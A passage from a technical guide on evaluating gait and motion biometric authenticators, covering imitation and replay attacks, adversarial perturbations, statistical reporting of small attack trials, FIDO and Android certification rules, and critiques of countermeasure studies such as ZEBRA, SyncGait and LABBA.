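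The test was easy for the attacker in two ways. The "photograph" was a frame from the same collection of treadmill recordings used to build the recognition system, so clothes and camera angle matched far better than they would in a picture from social media. The system also had to name one of the 34 people and could not reject a walk as unfamiliar. The 78% is therefore not an attack success rate for a motion authenticator. Hirose and colleagues also don't report how many people's systems a single master gait could pass, although from the name a reader would expect this to be the main result.

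The researchers also gave the generated silhouettes directly to the software, and nobody tried to walk that way past a camera. To use the silhouettes at a door, an attacker would need access to the data after it leaves the camera, or a way to make the camera record them. Bustard and colleagues note that holding a screen in front of the camera might work for replaying a recording, but that several cameras would require several synchronised screens.

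More recently, *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented software that alters silhouettes so that people can share gait recordings for medical research without revealing who they are. It moves each recording away from its owner's identity and towards that of a chosen target. In 120 pairings of 15 people with two targets, the closest match was the target 47.5% of the time on average, ranging from 32.5% to 56.7% across three recognition systems. The researchers tested each system on fakes made without using that system. They used only two targets, so the average could be quite different for other targets.

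Duan and colleagues also checked whether their tool relied on faint grey pixels, which a silhouette should not contain but often does. Forcing every pixel to black or white lowered the success rate only from 52.5% to 47.5%, so most of the effect came from changes to the visible outline.

### Generated skeletons for testing and training

Attack-AAIRS, described in *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2023), applies generated data to skeletons. The study used LiDAR recordings of nine people walking. Each skeleton had 13 joints, and each sample contained only three frames. A neural network classified each sample as one of the nine people.

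They trained a generator to produce skeletons that resembled ordinary synthetic ones but that the classifier misclassified. They then added these skeletons, with the correct labels, to the classifier's training data. Its accuracy on real, unaltered samples rose from 66.5% to 71.5%. A second version, already trained on a mix of real and ordinary synthetic skeletons, went from 72.2% to 72.7%. That half-point gain is far smaller than the variation between test runs, so it shows only that the extra training did no obvious harm.

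The researchers measured robustness by altering real test samples in five ways not used in training. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the classifier's accuracy on the altered samples.

| Perturbation | Change to the input | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | One step in a direction calculated to cause an error | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Basic iterative method | Several smaller steps of that kind | 13.5 | 11.0 |
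| Projected gradient descent | Several steps, kept within a set distance of the original | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Momentum iterative method | Several steps, each partly continuing the last | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | Random changes | 24.0 | 1.0 |

Some of the first version's improvement probably comes from better ordinary accuracy, which rose by 4.9 points. The measure counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, including errors the classifier would have made without any alteration. The second version is better evidence because its ordinary accuracy barely changed, yet it still gained 5 to 11 points against the four calculated perturbations.

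Even so, the classifier covers nine people and gets more than a quarter of unaltered samples wrong. The attack counted as successful if the classifier gave any wrong name, whereas an imitator has to be accepted as one particular victim. The generated skeletons scored only 4.1 on a quality scale from 1 to 9, against 8.4 for real ones, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could walk that way.

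### Small numerical changes and human imitation

A perturbation test checks whether a small change to the data in a recording can alter the system's decision. *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (2020) distinguishes such attacks from ordinary spoofing by their aim of leaving no visible trace. An imitator's changes to the data can be large and visible, but they are limited to what a body and its clothes allow.

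Neither test can replace the other. Suppose, for example, that a system multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by +0.5 or −0.5 and adds the results to get a score. Software that shifts every measurement by just 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, would raise it by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5.

A person who lifts their knees higher can't choose a direction for each measurement. Suppose lifting them raises 200 measurements by 0.2, twenty times as far as the software moved them. If 110 of those measurements have positive weights and 90 have negative ones, most of the effect cancels out and the score rises by only 0.5 × 0.2 × (110 − 90) = 2. Suppose putting on the victim's kind of coat also raises 200 measurements by 0.2, but 170 of them have positive weights and 30 have negative ones. The score then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × (170 − 30) = 14.

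If the attacker starts 4 points below the threshold, the perturbation succeeds but raising the knees does not. A tester who tried only the knees would miss the weakness. If the attacker starts 10 points below, the system withstands the perturbation but accepts the attacker in the coat. Training the system to ignore shifts of 0.01 might not help, because the coat produces much larger changes, and the system may rely on those same changes to recognise the victim.

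Which test matters more depends on where the attacker can act. Software that checks videos from the internet, as in the scenario of Hirose and colleagues, should be tested with generated and altered sequences, since anyone can submit one. For a camera with a protected connection at a laboratory door, it is more urgent to have people of similar build walk past in the laboratory's uniform.

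## How many trials to run and how to report them

The FIDO Alliance's certification test is a useful model for an imitation test because it fixes the number of people, the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance. The Alliance's *Resource Documentation* listed version 4.1, from January 2025, as active in September 2025, and no newer version appears to have replaced it.

The laboratory enrols 15 people and tries 14 kinds of attack on each of them, ten times per kind. Six kinds, such as a printed photograph of a face, are simple enough for a layman to prepare within a day. The other eight, such as a gelatine finger, take up to a week and some proficiency. That makes 150 attempts of each kind and 2,100 in all, at a threshold the vendor fixed beforehand. The product passes if no kind of attack succeeds more than 22 times in 150 (15%). The stricter levels allow at most 10 successes per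 kind (7%).

The limit applies to each kind of attack separately, which matters because a product that accepted every attempt of one kind and none of the other 13 would have an overall attack success rate of only 7.1%. There is no limit per victim, so all ten successes allowed at the stricter levels could be against the same person, who would then have no protection from that kind of attack.

The FIDO Alliance describes attacks only for fingerprints, faces, eyes and voices. For anything else, the vendor must propose the attacks and the FIDO Alliance must approve them. The maker of a gait authenticator would therefore propose the attacks on its own product, and it has little reason to include a well-informed imitator. The closest precedent is voice, where the rules are inconsistent. One table lists voice mimicry among the harder attacks that laboratories test, and another puts it in a third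 level that they do not test. An imitator who trains for more than a week also falls into that third level.

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* has separate rates for copies and imitation. The spoof acceptance rate covers copies such as moulds and recordings, and the imposter acceptance rate covers people who try to mimic the owner. Google introduced both measures in Android 8.1, according to the Android Developers Blog (2018). The only imitation test that Android describes is for voice, where participants hear the owner and try to sound the same.

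A tester of gait or gestures can keep the FIDO Alliance's fixed numbers and fixed threshold, but has to group attacks by how the imitator prepared, for example with video or with sensor data. The number of attacker-victim pairs matters more than the number of attempts, because an imitation depends on the person who performs it, while a gelatine finger works in much the same way whoever presses it.

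### What 19 successes in 80 attempts can show

In the virtual-reality test by Jeon and colleagues, imitators who had studied videos succeeded in 19 of 80 attempts at grabbing, or 23.8%. Another 80 attempts would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the result could be: if researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate *p* in *n* independent attempts, the Wilson interval is

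[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 19 successes in 80 attempts, it runs from about 16% to 34%.

The 80 attempts are not independent, however. They come from eight pairs with ten attempts each, and an imitator who succeeds once against a victim is more likely than the others to succeed again. A standard correction replaces *n* with a smaller, effective sample:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

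Here *m* is the number of attempts per pair and ρ is the correlation within pairs. The correlation is 0 if attempts by the same pair are no more alike than attempts by different pairs, and 1 if every pair either always succeeds or always fails. Jeon and colleagues do not publish results for each pair, so ρ is unknown. If it is 0.3, the 80 attempts are equivalent to 80 ÷ 3.7, or about 22, independent attempts, and the interval widens to 11–45%. If it is 1, they are equivalent to eight independent attempts, and the interval widens to 7–58%.

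The table shows what a tester would gain from more attempts or more pairs, assuming the same success rate and a correlation of 0.3.

| Pairs | Attempts per pair | Total attempts | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 22 | 11% to 45% |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 26 | 12% to 43% |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 41 | 13% to 39% |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 62 | 15% to 36% |

Ten times as many attempts by the same eight pairs would add almost no information. Android requires at least ten enrolled people with ten attempts each, and recommends 385 attempts per person for a margin of error of five percentage points. The 385 comes from a formula that assumes independent attempts. With ten pairs and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts by the same pair, the 3,850 attempts would be worth about 33 independent ones. They would also take about 32 hours at 30 seconds each, and a human imitator would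 be far better practised at the last attempt than at the first.

Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow for the grabbing result, because the eight pairs share two victims and four attackers. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) studied this kind of overlap in face recognition in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. They simulated 50 people with five pictures each, which gives about 31,000 comparisons between different people. Intervals that treated these comparisons as independent were too narrow, and they missed the true FAR more often as more people were added. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval with an effective sample size that reflects how strongly comparisons involving the same person vary together. Under their formula, that size can be as small as half the number of people, or 25 in the simulation.

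They also accept the double-or-nothing bootstrap when errors are not too rare. The software randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2, weights each comparison by the product of its two people's weights, and recalculates the error rate. The spread of the rates over many repetitions shows the uncertainty. An imitation test could do the same with separate random weights for victims and imitators, provided there are enough of both, since two victims are too few for any formula to show how much victims differ.

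The FIDO Alliance allows for uncertainty when it measures the FAR against strangers, but not when it measures attacks. For strangers, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit. (The method for calculating the interval closely resembles one that Fogliato and colleagues found to give overly narrow intervals.) For attacks, only the observed count matters. Ten successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, even if all the attempts are independent. A product with a true rate of exactly 7% would pass on any one kind of attack about half the time. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance, but a vendor who doesn't may still pass.

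### When nobody gets in

After the imitators had studied the videos, none of their 80 attempts at typing succeeded, a result Jeon and colleagues call "complete robustness". If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of no successes in 80 independent attempts is (1 − r)⁸⁰. This is 5% when *r* is about 3.7%, so the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The simplest textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, should not be used because it would run from 0% to 0% here.

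The limit of 3.7% again depends on the attempts being independent. With an effective sample of 22 it rises to about 13%, and if each of the eight pairs counts only once, to 31%. When a product never rejects its owners, the FIDO Alliance cautiously counts each person once, so if 25 people make ten attempts each, it bases the upper limit for the FRR on 25 observations, not 250. A tester who counted pairs in the same way would need 42 pairs with no successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 7%.

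### Several tries on one device

The FIDO Alliance recommends turning off any limit on the number of tries during the test, so that the laboratory can make all its attempts. But an owner needs to know how likely an imitator is to get in before the device asks for a PIN. If every try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 23.8% per try, this is 56% for three tries and 74% for five. A product that only just meets the FIDO Alliance's 7% limit would let an attacker in within five tries 30% of the time, and one that only just meets the 15% limit would do so 56% of the time.

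The figures are lower if a few pairs account for most of the successes. Suppose that all 19 successful grabs came from two of the eight pairs, one succeeding in nine of its ten attempts and the other in all ten. Those two would almost certainly get in within five tries and the other six never would, so the average chance would be about 25% instead of 74%. If four pairs each succeeded 47.5% of the time and the other four never did, the average would be 48%. The same 23.8% success rate can mean that most imitators get in within five tries, or that a quarter of them get in almost at once and the rest never do.

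Learning has the opposite effect, because an imitator who improves with each try will do better than the formula predicts. Measuring the result is safer than calculating it. The tester records the order of the attempts and counts the pairs in which the imitator gets in within the number of tries the device allows.

### Picking the best of many attacks

An attacker will use whatever works best, so a tester should look for the best attack too. But the best of many results is partly a matter of luck. Kumar and colleagues tested 178 recorded walking patterns. Suppose that each pattern provides 18 windows, and that the system accepts every window with a probability of 5% whichever pattern it comes from. The probability that a given pattern gets four or more of its 18 windows accepted is about 1.1%. The probability that at least one of the 178 does so is

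1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁷⁸ ≈ 86%

The most successful pattern will usually appear to have a success rate of at least 22%, even though no pattern is better than any other.

This calculation assumes that all windows and all patterns are independent. Neighbouring windows overlap and tend to be accepted or rejected together, which raises the best result. If the system accepted either all 18 windows of a pattern or none of them, some pattern would almost certainly reach 100%. Patterns from the same walker can resemble each other, which lowers the best result because there are fewer independent chances of a high one. The 59% that Kumar and colleagues report is well above 22%, so luck among independent windows can't explain it, but the calculation doesn't show how much of it is due to overlap.

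The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of data and measure it on another. If a pattern did best only by luck, its rate will fall back to about 5% on the new data. Android's face and fingerprint tests use this separation. Testers find the most effective way to present a copy during a calibration phase, and only attempts in a separate test phase count. For walking patterns, the second set should come from another day, as in a baseline test.

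A tester can hold a qualifying round for 30 volunteers and keep the five who imitate their victims most closely, but should discard the qualifying scores and report only their later attempts. The report should also state how many attacks and imitators the tester tried before choosing.

### Choosing victims and imitators

A test with few victims can easily miss the people who are most at risk. If one owner in ten is easy to imitate, two randomly chosen victims would include no such person 81% of the time, and 15 victims, the FIDO Alliance's number, would include none 21% of the time. It takes 29 victims to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%. Choosing victims from across the range of baseline results, as recommended earlier, may also help.

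The participants should also resemble the product's customers. The FIDO Alliance requires 25% to 40% of the test subjects to be in each of three age groups (18 to 30, 31 to 50, and over 50) and 40% to 60% to be women. It warns that a vendor's employees may differ from customers in ways that affect the results. Many studies of imitation have recruited students and colleagues. None of the 24 people in the study by Jeon and colleagues was over 40, so the study did not test whether older users are easier or harder to imitate.

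The FIDO Alliance advises against including identical twins and leaves them out of its attack tests. For an imitation test, it may be better to recruit some relatives and report their results separately, since a sibling often has a similar build, access to the device and years of familiarity with how the owner moves.

The choice of imitators depends on what the tester wants to find out. Randomly chosen volunteers show how often a typical colleague or guest would succeed. People selected for skill in a qualifying round show what a determined attacker could achieve by recruiting them. A single average over both groups would not measure either of these.

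If every imitator has only one victim, the tester can't tell whether a success is due to a gifted imitator or an easy victim. Each imitator should therefore attack several victims, and several imitators should attack each victim. For example, 15 imitators who each attack three of 15 victims make 45 pairs. With five attempts per pair, the test has 225 attempts, which take less than two hours at 30 seconds each. Recruiting and preparing the imitators takes most of the effort, so there is little reason not to record and publish the results for every pair.

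### Preparing the imitators

Imitators need a reason to try hard. A bonus for each success, as in Khan and colleagues' swipe experiment, resembles a thief's motivation more closely than a flat fee does. Participants still need a basic payment for their time, so that nobody feels they have to continue to earn the bonus.

Laboratories check artificial fingers and masks before using them in tests. The FIDO Alliance suggests trying them on a comparable system that has no attack detection, and for Android testing, a copy is invalid if it can't pass there. This check doesn't work for imitators because most motion authenticators have no separate attack detection to turn off, so a tester who dropped everyone unable to pass would keep only the successes. The tester must therefore be able to apply the minimum standard recommended earlier for careless imitators without using the system's score.

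To separate the effect of information from that of practice, the tester can randomly assign imitators to four groups:

| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| No video | Control group | Effect of practice alone |
| Video | Effect of video alone | Combined effect |

The groups that practise get the same number of practice attempts and the same feedback. If only the group with both video and practice does well, video helps people who can try out what they have seen. The design needs four times as many imitators as a single group, and small groups can differ by chance. The tester can reduce this problem by comparing how much each pair improved on its first attempts with ordinary movements, which were recommended earlier. The order of the victims should vary from one imitator to the next, so that no victim is always imitated by people who are fresh or tired.

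### Protecting participants and their recordings

The university's ethics board approved the study by Jeon and colleagues. Participants gave informed consent and could take breaks or withdraw at any time without penalty. These precautions are ordinary for a study with human subjects, but an imitation test carries a further risk for the victims, who cannot change their walk afterwards as they could a password. The test produces videos and sensor recordings suitable for imitating them, as well as people who have practised doing so.

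Victims should consent separately to being recorded, to being imitated and to any later use of the recordings. It is safer to choose people who do not use the product being tested to protect their own accounts. Imitators can study the recordings on the laboratory's equipment without taking copies home, and the tester can set a date for deleting the recordings.

Removing names does not make motion recordings anonymous, since models like the one by Miller and colleagues can often recognise people by how they move. To let others check the results, a tester could publish the scores and decisions for each pair under code numbers, and share the recordings with researchers only under an agreement.

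The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to encrypt enrolled patterns and stored attempts, and to keep participants' identities and other personal information out of the report. The laboratory also logs the time, tester, type, and expected and actual outcome of every attempt. It keeps this log, but the FIDO Alliance may ask to see it. This suits imitation tests because the laboratory or the Alliance can investigate a surprising result without the vendor learning which employee was easy to imitate.

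### What the report has to state

Readers need to know how testers counted attempts in which the sensor captured nothing usable. The FIDO Alliance counts such an attempt as a failed attack, because the product may have responded to the attack by refusing to record it. Android leaves it out of the total. Suppose that, of 100 imitation attempts, a system accepts 6 and gets no usable data from 20. The success rate is 6% by the first method and 7.5% by the second, so the system meets a 7% limit only by the first. Gait tests can easily produce unusable attempts, since an imitator who walks unevenly may produce no gait cycles that the software can find. The report should give the numbers of total, accepted and unusable attempts, so that readers can calculate either rate.

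The FIDO Alliance's reporting rules run to several dozen items, many of which concern materials such as gelatine and silicone. For a test with human imitators, the report should state:

- **The attacker.** How the tester chose, paid and prepared the imitators, what they knew about the victim and the system, what experience they had, and the attack potential with the value for each factor.
- **The threshold.** Its value, when the tester fixed it and on which data, and the FAR against strangers and the FRR at that threshold.
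- **The pairs.** The number of victims, imitators and pairs, who attacked whom and in what order, and how similar they were in build, age and sex.
- **The attempts.** The number per pair, including practice, what counted as one attempt, what feedback the imitator got, and how many pairs got in within the number of tries that the device allows.
- **The results for each victim.** A grid of successes by victim and imitator, both before and after preparation, with the overall rate, its confidence interval and the correlation assumed or measured within pairs.
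- **The exclusions.** Every attempt, imitator and victim left out, the reason, whether the tester set the rule beforehand, and the success rate with them included.
- **What the test did not cover.** For example, imitators with sensor data, training for longer than a week, enrolment and attack on different days, relatives of the victim, or data injected behind the sensor.

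## Testing whether a countermeasure holds

If imitators get in and the maker adds a check to stop them, the tester has to run the test again. The retest needs imitators who know that the check exists and roughly how it works, because a real attacker who learns about it will try to get around it. The retest also has to use a threshold at which the system rejects its owner as often as before. Otherwise, a stricter threshold could keep imitators out and the tester would wrongly credit the new check.

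In the invented example from the beginning, the system accepts four of the imitator's five attempts at a threshold of 0.60 and two at 0.68. A maker who added a useless check and raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.68 at the same time could report that the check had halved the attack success rate. The higher threshold alone would have caused that drop, and it would also have raised the owner's FRR from 20% to 30%.

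Researchers in other fields of machine-learning security have made both mistakes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which examines filters for language models, notes that in 2018 researchers traced the apparent strength of a family of defences to faulty evaluation, and that in 2020 others made adapting the attack to the defence a requirement. Its own experiment found a problem that a stronger attack would not reveal. The same defence had a significant benefit in three of four settings or in none, depending on a scoring detail. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), which studied attacks that try to tell whether particular data went into a model's training, shows how much adaptation can matter. One defence cut an unadapted attack's score to 0.548, where guessing scores 0.5, but the score rose to 0.694 once the attacker took the defence into account.

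### Imitators who knew what to copy

ZEBRA, a system that logs people out of shared computers, has been tested against human imitators. The user wears a bracelet with an IMU, and software compares the bracelet's movements with the typing, scrolling and mouse use that the computer registers. If the two stop matching, somebody else is probably at the keyboard. In the designers' own test, imitators tried to copy everything the victim was doing at another computer, and ZEBRA soon logged them out.

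Huhta, Shrestha and colleagues (2015), in *Pitfalls in Designing Zero-Effort Deauthentication*, rebuilt ZEBRA and tested it with 20 victims. Two members of the research team, who knew how the system worked, played the attackers. When they copied all of the victim's activities, the system logged them out within seven windows, or about a minute and a half. When they chose which activities to copy, they stayed logged in for the full ten minutes in 40% of cases. A rule that tolerated one failed window raised this to 45%. Neither rule logged out a legitimate user in 80 ten-minute recordings.

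The people, threshold and window were the same in both attacks, so the difference comes from the attackers' strategy and perhaps from practice, since they made the selective attack second. Practice is unlikely to explain much of it, because a third attack, with another selective strategy, did no better than the second. The 40% comes from only two attackers, so it is a poor estimate of what other people would achieve, but it does show that the original test used too weak an attacker.

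Huhta and colleagues trace the weakness to a design that let the person at the keyboard influence which data the system compared. They suggest that the bracelet's data should also trigger comparisons, but warn that this could log out genuine users when the software misreads a movement. Any test of this fix would also have to count those logouts.

### SyncGait: a video and a phone

SyncGait, the drone-delivery system from December 2025, also compares the drone's video with the phone's IMU data. Software converts both recordings to a common time and frame of reference and checks whether the hand in the video moves like the phone. A separate one-class model on the phone checks the customer's gait. Each attempt uses 4.5 seconds of walking, and both checks must accept it.

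Ling and colleagues tested two attacks on the system, each with and without imitation. In a relay attack, the attacker walks towards the drone while the real customer, who is walking somewhere else, unknowingly supplies the phone data. In a hijacking attack, the attacker has the customer's phone or a working copy of its software. The table shows the share of attempts that each check accepted.

| Attack | Video and phone agree | Gait is the customer's | Both checks |
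|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.78% | 99.93% | 0.78% |
| Hijacking | 99.73% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Relay with imitation | 0.80% | 99.94% | 0.80% |
| Hijacking with imitation | 99.75% | 0.82% | 0.82% |

Each check alone accepts more than 99% of the attacks it was not built for, so the system needs both. But the last column repeats the lower of the two rates before it, because none of these attackers had to defeat two working checks. Against someone who has stolen the phone, SyncGait works like an ordinary gait authenticator, since comparing the recordings adds almost no protection.

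The table also shows that imitation helped in one case. It raised the acceptance rate for hijackers about ninefold, from 0.09% to 0.82%, while relay attackers gained almost nothing. The paper emphasises that every rate is below 1%, which is true but hides this difference. (Its text gives 0.98% for hijacking with imitation where the table has 0.82%.)

The paper doesn't report the FRR at the threshold used in these attacks. It reports an EER of 0.09% for the whole system, but probably at a different threshold. Owners have to pass both checks, so the system must reject them at least as often as the gait check alone does. The gait check has an EER of 0.26%, yet it accepted only 0.09% of hijackers who imitated nobody. This suggests that the attack test used a stricter threshold, at which the gait check would reject more than 0.26% of the owners' attempts. The attack test also used separate recordings,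 which might also explain the gap. An FRR of 1% or 2% would be acceptable for collecting a parcel, but readers can't tell from the paper whether it was that low.

### How well the SyncGait imitators were prepared

The imitation test had six attacker-victim pairs and 1,200 samples. The threat model describes a determined attacker who films the victim secretly, analyses the video, practises and keeps adjusting. The account of the test says only that the attackers imitated the victim after observing an authentication, not how long they prepared, whether they had feedback, or whether they resembled their victims in build.

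If half the samples came from hijacking, 0.82% is about five accepted samples. The researchers cut each walk into five samples, so one successful walk could account for all of them, or one imitator might have been accepted on several days. A table of results by pair would settle this. As with the five mime artists, six pairs are too few to rule out that a substantial minority of people could learn to pass.

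Preparation seems to matter for this type of defence. G2Auth, an earlier drone system, compares video with phone data while the customer waves the phone. Ling and colleagues cite it and report that trained imitators succeeded in up to 26% of attacks, though their comparison table lists it as resistant to imitation. An arm swing may be harder to copy than a deliberate wave, but SyncGait's imitators may also have had less training. To find out, testers would need to give both systems' imitators the same preparation, tell them which check they have to pass, and show them its score during practice.

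### Detecting replay

A replay detector is meant to check that the movement is happening now and that a living person is making it. NIST considers a process resistant to replay if each response must contain something fresh, such as the answer to a new challenge. Passwords fail this test because they are the same every time, and so does a system that requires only the user's normal walk.

*Pistis* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2022) added a vibration-based check to gait authentication on wearable devices. In tests with 50 people, it distinguished humans from non-humans with 100% accuracy and recognised users with 99.53% accuracy. *Pistis* was an early attempt to deal with attacks that the ordinary FAR does not measure. But a person who imitates the victim's walk is human, so the 100% result is not evidence that the system resists imitation. The 99.53% is an overall accuracy and cannot be converted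 into a FAR or FRR without the numbers of genuine and impostor attempts.

*A-Live* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) describes a system that checks for a living person using IMU data alone. It detects tiny involuntary movements that other software usually filters out as noise. The company's researchers tested it on 101 models of automated phones and tablets and on a robotic platform meant to move a device as a person would, and report an accuracy above 99.5%. The system could stop a machine that moves a phone to reproduce a recorded walk. It isn't designed to tell one person from another, so a human imitator should pass as easily as the owner.

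A report on a motion authenticator should list replay and imitation results in separate rows. Testers should also test a replay detector against its own informed attacker. For a system like A-Live, they should use both a fixed set of movements chosen beforehand and a robot whose operators can see the detector's decisions and adjust the movement.

### Judging several gait cycles together

One gait cycle is a small, noisy sample. Hizeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which data from the wrist, where gait is harder to measure, gave acceptable error rates once the system combined several cycles. Combining cycles should also stop the single lucky match described earlier, but it helps less against an imitator whose walk is consistently close to the victim's.

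Lyu and colleagues built such a defence against the colluding honour guards described earlier. It discards the strength of each acceleration and keeps the direction, so every reading becomes a point on a sphere. The system aligns the cycles with time warping, then adds up the angles between the paired readings. The EER on the shared walk was 8.03% with one cycle per decision and 7.32% with three. Using more than three cycles rejected more attackers but also more genuine users, and the EER rose.

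On the guards' own natural walks the EER was 7.95%, so the shared walk no longer gave the colluders any visible advantage. Most of this improvement must come from using direction, since going from one cycle to three lowered the EER by only 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also chose three cycles because that gave the lowest EER on their own data, and with 20 people a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

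The guards had trained before the defence existed. Their instructions covered speed, stride and foot height, and nobody retrained them to match the direction of acceleration. The test therefore shows that an attack prepared for one system failed on another. It does not show how well the guards could do after training with the new system's scores as feedback.

None of the most successful attackers reached the 50% confidence that the system required. The victims themselves fell short in 7% of cases, mostly near the end of a walk, when they may have been getting ready to take out the phone. But some of the attackers' gait cycles would have scored as high as 55.2% if an earlier filter, intended for stumbles, had not discarded them as abnormal. This is another weakness, because an engineer who relaxed the filter to help people with an uneven gait might let attackers through.

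*Active Attack that Exploits Biometric Similarity Difference and Basic Countermeasures* (Lyu, Cai and Wang, 2022) describes an earlier version of the defence, which had an EER of 5.3% and updated itself from newly detected attacks. Updates of this kind cannot use a successful imitation unless someone reports the break-in.

### Changing the task

A system can also require a different movement each time, such as a faster walk or a new word written in the air. A recording of an earlier movement then won't match, and an imitator who has practised one movement has to produce another. Gharib and colleagues review similar checks for faces, such as requests to blink or turn the head. They find these checks effective against simple replay but inconvenient, and still vulnerable to more sophisticated replay and mechanical help.

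There is very little evidence on imitation. In the walking, swiping, typing and headset tests described earlier, people generally practised the same task they later attacked. An imitator can hear or read the new instruction as well as the owner can, so changing the task helps only if the owner's manner carries over to the new task and the imitator's copy of it does not. Asking for a random word would add little to a system that does not check the word, such as the air-writing one that Rack and colleagues tested.

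In a fair test, imitators would know every possible task and could practise any of them, but would learn which one was chosen only at the moment of attack. Owners need to be tested on the same tasks. If they enrolled with a normal walk and the system asks for a fast one, the FRR has to be measured on fast walks.

### Limiting attempts and asking for a second factor

Neither of these measures makes a movement harder to copy. NIST allows at most five consecutive failures on a biometric, or ten if the system has a tested detector for fakes. The system must then impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try, and it must switch the biometric off after 50 failures (100 with a detector). If an imitator succeeds at SyncGait's rate of 0.82% and each try is independent, the chance of getting in is about 4% within five tries and 34% within 50. The 50-failure limit therefore matters a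 good deal when an attacker can keep the phone for an hour.

The limits on failed attempts count only consecutive failures, so the count resets whenever the owner logs in. A flatmate may therefore get a new set of tries every day, while a thief gets only one set. A test that stops at the first lockout measures resistance only to the thief.

The physical authenticator that NIST requires alongside a biometric protects well against an imitator who doesn't have the device. But the device is often the phone that records the movement, so someone who steals it has the physical factor and only needs to defeat the motion check, as in SyncGait's hijacking test. The tester should therefore report the attack success rate for an imitator who has the device, without multiplying it by the probability of theft.

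NIST also requires a non-biometric alternative. If a PIN alone can replace the motion check, an attacker who has seen the owner type the PIN can skip that check, so the test should include the alternative too.

### LABBA: six attacks named and none tested

*LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) describes a system that uses a small language model to decide whether to accept a person. The system recognises people by the sound of their blowing at a phone, so it is a behavioural biometric but not a motion authenticator. One could build a gait system the same way. Software compares a new recording with the enrolled ones on features such as loudness, number of blows and pauses. It writes the results into a prompt, either as labels like "good" or "weak" or as scores from 0 to 100. The model then accepts or rejects the person and gives a reason.

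The paper lists six attacks but tests none of them: samples generated to land close to the threshold, imitation, theft of stored patterns, replay, synthetic data and attacks on the language model itself. The "adversary" attempts in its evaluation are other participants' ordinary recordings, so they measure the FAR against zero-effort impostors. The paper argues that replay is difficult because the sound is hard to reproduce. It also argues that imitation is difficult because blowing patterns are complex, but the same kind of argument failed for swipes.

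The results for ordinary use are also hard to interpret:

| Version | Strangers accepted (FAR) | Owners rejected (FRR) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the language model | 0.13% | 43.64% | 21.89% |
| With labels | 0.21% | 18.27% | 9.24% |
| With scores | 0.38% | 13.80% | 7.09% |

The FRR falls sharply, but the FAR rises by more than half with labels and almost triples with scores. Lowering the original system's threshold would also have reduced the FRR and raised the FAR. Halim and colleagues call the last column an EER, but it is an HTER, and it does not compare the versions fairly. A fair comparison would use the same FAR for every version.

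The version without the language model also decides from a single similarity score, while the other two also receive the number, length and spacing of the blows. Any improvement may come from that extra information. The researchers would have to test an ordinary classifier with the same features before crediting the language model. The prompt contains no separate information about the surroundings, so the "context" that the model weighs consists of these comparisons.

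The headline accuracy of 99.46% is less impressive than it looks, because a system that rejected every pair would score about 98.2%. With ten recordings from each of 50 people, only about 1.8% of all possible pairs come from the same person.

The language model takes 8 to 12 seconds per decision on a laptop, which the researchers acknowledge is too slow for practical use. They also leave to future work whether it gives the same answer when given the same input twice. This is urgent for a security test because, if the answer varies, an imitator could get in by repeating much the same attempt.

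### The cost to legitimate users

Every added check is another chance to reject the owner. Three independent checks that each reject 5% of an owner's attempts would together reject about 14%. To keep the old FRR, the maker has to relax each check, which loses some of the added protection. This is the practical reason to compare systems at the same FRR.

An average FRR can also look acceptable when some people can hardly use the system. NIST recommends a rate below 5%. If a system rejects 95% of its users 2% of the time and the remaining 5% 60% of the time, the average is 4.9%. The second group might include people with a limp, a heavy bag or a walking stick. Each person's failures are also correlated, so someone with a sprained ankle will probably fail all five tries and be locked out by a limit meant for attackers.

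Mecca (2018), in a doctoral thesis on gait recognition, notes that researchers class gait as a "soft" biometric because it is not fully permanent and is sensitive to conditions. Tests of countermeasures hardly cover these weaknesses. SyncGait was tested on 31 people aged 22 to 45. It worked about equally well at slow, normal and fast speeds, and its error rates changed little when six people returned weekly for five weeks. But accuracy was lower when people held the phone in their left hand, and the paper reports no test with injured people or heavy loads. The honour guards whom Lyu and colleagues tested are a very poor sample for estimating how often the defence would reject a 75-year-old.

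A tester can recruit older people and people who use walking aids, and ask others to come back with a loaded rucksack or in different shoes. A study lasting several months will probably also include a few people who get injured. The tester should measure the FRR for each group at the threshold used in the imitation test.

Systems can follow slow changes in the owner's walk by updating the stored pattern from recent successful attempts. NIST permits this, and Ling and colleagues suggest it for SyncGait. It should help with ageing but not with a sudden injury, because the system rejects the changed walk and so never updates from it. But if the system accepts an imitator, it may add that walk to the owner's pattern and make the next attempt easier. A retest of a system that updates itself should therefore continue after the first successful imitation and measure whether the imitator's success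 rate rises.
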